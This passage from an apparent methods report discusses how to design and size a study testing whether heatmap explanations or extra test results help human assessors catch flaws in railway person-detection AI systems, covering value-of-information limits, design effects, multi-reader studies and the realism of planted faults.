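The first experiment is in one way more relevant to assessors, because predicting an AI's decisions is a task about the AI and judging a meal is not. Prediction tests may therefore still be useful to assessors. But the results show that an explanation's advantage on one task may disappear or reverse on another, so the main test should be whether explanations improve the decision to approve or reject.

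Prediction questions could still help explain the results, but they need careful scoring. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, asked 86 people to predict which of 36 squares an AI would choose in a board game. A random guess would be right less than 3 per cent of the time, and right-or-wrong scoring treats a near miss the same as a wild guess. Koujalgi and colleagues propose giving partial credit based on how highly the AI rated the predicted move. Similarly, an assessor could rank several scenes by how likely the detector is to miss the person, and the researchers running the test could compare her ranking with the detector's confidence scores.

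Stumpf and colleagues, by contrast, write that performance and reliance are not relevant when someone audits an AI. They recommend measuring the auditor's understanding and self-reported trust, along with the quality and coverage of the explanations. They are right that an assessor does not share a task with the detector, so there is no team performance to measure. But high trust would be a bad result if the detector were flawed, and whether the assessor reaches the right verdict is also a kind of performance, the one that protects people near the railway.

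### The most an explanation could add

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should calculate how well a perfect assessor would do. Suppose a careful reading of the basic dossiers reveals a warning sign for 16 of the 20 flawed detectors and 2 of the 20 sound ones. A perfect assessor would reject these 18 and approve the other 22. She would lose two points for rejecting two sound detectors and eight for approving four flawed ones, or ten in total. Someone who rejected every detector without reading anything would lose 20, so reading the dossiers can save at most ten points.

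Guo and colleagues call this saving the theoretic value:

Δ = *R*(with the information) − *R*(without it)

Here *R* is the average score of an ideal decision-maker who knows how the evidence relates to the truth. The next step is to measure how much of the value people already obtain without explanations. If real assessors lose 13 points with the basic dossier, an explanation that helps them use it better can save at most three. If they lose 18, it could save up to eight. A small pilot without explanations would therefore show whether the full study is worthwhile. Guo and colleagues applied this method to Bansal and colleagues' review experiments and found that the explanations contained little useful information that people were not already using, so the calculation would have predicted the experiments' disappointing results.

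They also prove that an explanation calculated from the AI's inputs and output adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has those inputs, because it can only rearrange information the reasoner has. It helps people by directing them to things they overlook, such as an important sentence in a review.

An assessor's dossier, by contrast, contains only some of the detector's inputs and outputs. A heatmap also depends on the network's internal calculations, so it may give the assessor new information. If heatmaps revealed warning signs for two more of the flawed detectors, the ideal assessor would lose six points instead of ten. The researchers should calculate the limit with and without the heatmaps. If the two limits are equal, the heatmaps can help only by drawing attention to evidence already in the dossier.

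Guo and colleagues also tried the method on a small audit. They trained two language models, only one of them on data that included toxic comments, and asked another language model, standing in for a human judge, to identify which was which. The explanations listed features that had been active inside the model. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but the judge's accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three features and by 4 with five. The task resembles an assessor's, but because no people took part, the audit shows how to do the calculation, not how well assessors would perform.

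The limit also helps explain why assessors lose points. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the loss in decisions with AI advice into the loss from following the advice too often or too rarely and the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. The same division works for approvals. Suppose an assessor approves 22 detectors, the ideal number, but seven of them are flawed. She loses 14 points for those and five for the sound detectors she rejected, a total of 19, which is barely better than rejecting everything. Telling her to be stricter would not address the cause, which is her choice of detectors rather than the number she approves.

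### How many assessors and detectors

Twenty-four assessors judging 40 detectors make 960 decisions, but these contain much less information than 960 independent ones. Some assessors are stricter than others, so one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. For a comparison between groups of assessors, statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

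Here *m* is the number of decisions per assessor and *ρ* is the correlation between decisions by the same assessor. If *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, and the 960 decisions give about as much information as 196 independent ones.

Having each assessor judge more detectors hardly helps. If the 24 assessors judged 80 detectors each, their 1,920 decisions would be worth about 216 independent ones, and that figure could never exceed 240 however many detectors they judged. Recruiting 48 assessors to judge 20 detectors each would keep the total at 960 decisions but make them worth about 331.

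Suppose 12 of the assessors receive heatmaps and 12 receive extra test results. Missed flaws can be counted only on the 20 flawed detectors. If assessors approve about half of these, the study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 22 percentage points between the groups at the usual threshold for statistical significance. It would probably not detect a difference of ten points, which could still matter a great deal for safety.

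The detectors are also a sample, so another 20 flawed detectors could give a different average effect. For example, heatmaps may help assessors when the flaw involves a maintenance sign but do harm when it involves soft focus. If the effect of heatmaps varies between detectors with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 20 detectors has a standard error of 5.6 points, even with a thousand assessors. Including this error raises the smallest difference that the study could reliably detect from 22 points to about 27.

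Radiologists address this problem with multi-reader, multi-case studies, in which several doctors ("readers") interpret images from many patients ("cases") and the analysis accounts for differences among both. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires this design when it evaluates new imaging methods before they go on sale. The FDA's guidance on computer-assisted detection, *Clinical Performance Assessment*, lists possible sources of bias, and assessment bodies could adapt that list.

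*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* recommends choosing the smallest difference that would matter to patients, then finding how many readers and cases give at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Obuchowski (2000) calculated that researchers can make up for fewer patients with more readers, and vice versa, but that four readers are usually too few when readers vary widely. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, 17 radiologists read images from 500 patients, half of whom had cancer. A railway study could not easily include as many cases, because a dossier takes far longer to read than a mammogram.

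In many of these studies, each radiologist reads the same images with both methods, often at least a month apart. This removes the effect of one reader being stricter than another. An assessor who had found the vest fault would probably remember it after a month, so she should see each detector only once. She could judge 20 detectors with heatmaps and 20 with extra test results, while another assessor gets the other version of each dossier.

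With this arrangement, a study of 24 assessors could reliably detect a difference of about 12 points for these particular detectors, or 20 points when the study allows for variation between detectors, compared with 22 and 27 points for separate groups. The calculation assumes that heatmaps affect all assessors equally, so the true improvement over separate groups would be somewhat smaller. Heatmaps in the first half may also teach an assessor to look for vests in the second. Half of the assessors should therefore begin with the test results, and the researchers should check whether the order made a difference. The unfaithful heatmaps still need a separate group, because an assessor who discovered the deception would distrust every later map.

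To detect a ten-point difference under the same assumptions, the researchers would need roughly 100 flawed detectors and 70 assessors, each judging 20 of those detectors, so few assessment bodies could run the study alone.

### What a perfect result would prove

An assessor who finds all 20 planted faults could still have a miss rate of up to about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Someone who misses a proportion *m* of faults would find 20 independent ones in a row with probability (1 − *m*)²⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *m* is 14 per cent.

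To show that her miss rate is below 5 per cent, an assessor would have to find 59 faults out of 59, and to show that it is below 1 per cent, 299 out of 299. These figures also assume that each fault is a separate test of her ability. Five detectors that rely on the same orange vest don't count as five separate tests, because an assessor who recognises the fault in one will probably recognise it in the others.

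The study can therefore show which of two kinds of evidence is better with far less data than it would need to show that any assessment is reliable enough for a railway. An assessment body would be wrong to use a perfect score to justify fewer tests.

### Whether planted faults are too artificial

Researchers plant faults they have thought of and can measure, but a real detector may have several weak faults nobody has imagined. Real dossiers also have missing data and unclear writing. Assessors might therefore find planted faults more easily than the faults they encounter at work.

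One remedy is to include detectors that developers withdrew after discovering a fault in testing or use. The dossier would contain only what the developer knew before the discovery. These cases are more realistic than planted faults, but developers may not want to share them, and the detectors may have other, unknown faults. Including both planted and natural faults would show whether assessors respond to them in the same way.

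Planted faults are also more informative when assessors miss them than when they catch them. If most assessors with heatmaps approve a detector that relies almost entirely on vests, they are unlikely to do better when it relies on vests only slightly. If most of them reject it, that is much weaker evidence that they would notice the slight reliance.

Artificial faults matter less when researchers only compare two kinds of evidence, because they affect both groups, as long as they do not favour either kind. If a model relies on a maintenance sign, this is easy to see on a heatmap, but a standard set of tests may never vary the sign. Standard tests are more likely to reveal that a model performs poorly in fog, which is hard to see on a heatmap. Researchers should report results for each kind of fault, and ask both people who prefer heatmaps and people who prefer tests to help choose the faults.

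### Whether there are enough assessors

Five groups of 24 would require 120 assessors. It would be more realistic to use practising assessors to compare faithful heatmaps with extra test results, because that comparison directly helps an assessment body decide what to request. Safety engineers could fill the placebo and unfaithful groups, which mainly help explain why heatmaps work or fail. The engineers should also judge some dossiers with faithful heatmaps and some with no heatmaps, so that all their results have a proper comparison.

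Assessment bodies could share the same dossiers and combine their results. They would have to keep the faults secret, since an assessor who already knew about a fault could not give a useful result. The two-day exercise would be easier to justify if it also served as training, and each assessor was told at the end which faults she had missed.

A body with only six assessors could still run a useful study by having each one judge all 40 detectors, half with heatmaps and half with extra tests. This study could detect differences as small as about 29 points, compared with 27 points for 24 assessors in separate groups. Six people are too few to represent assessors in general, especially if heatmaps help some and mislead others, but that doesn't matter if the body only wants to know whether its own six should use heatmaps.
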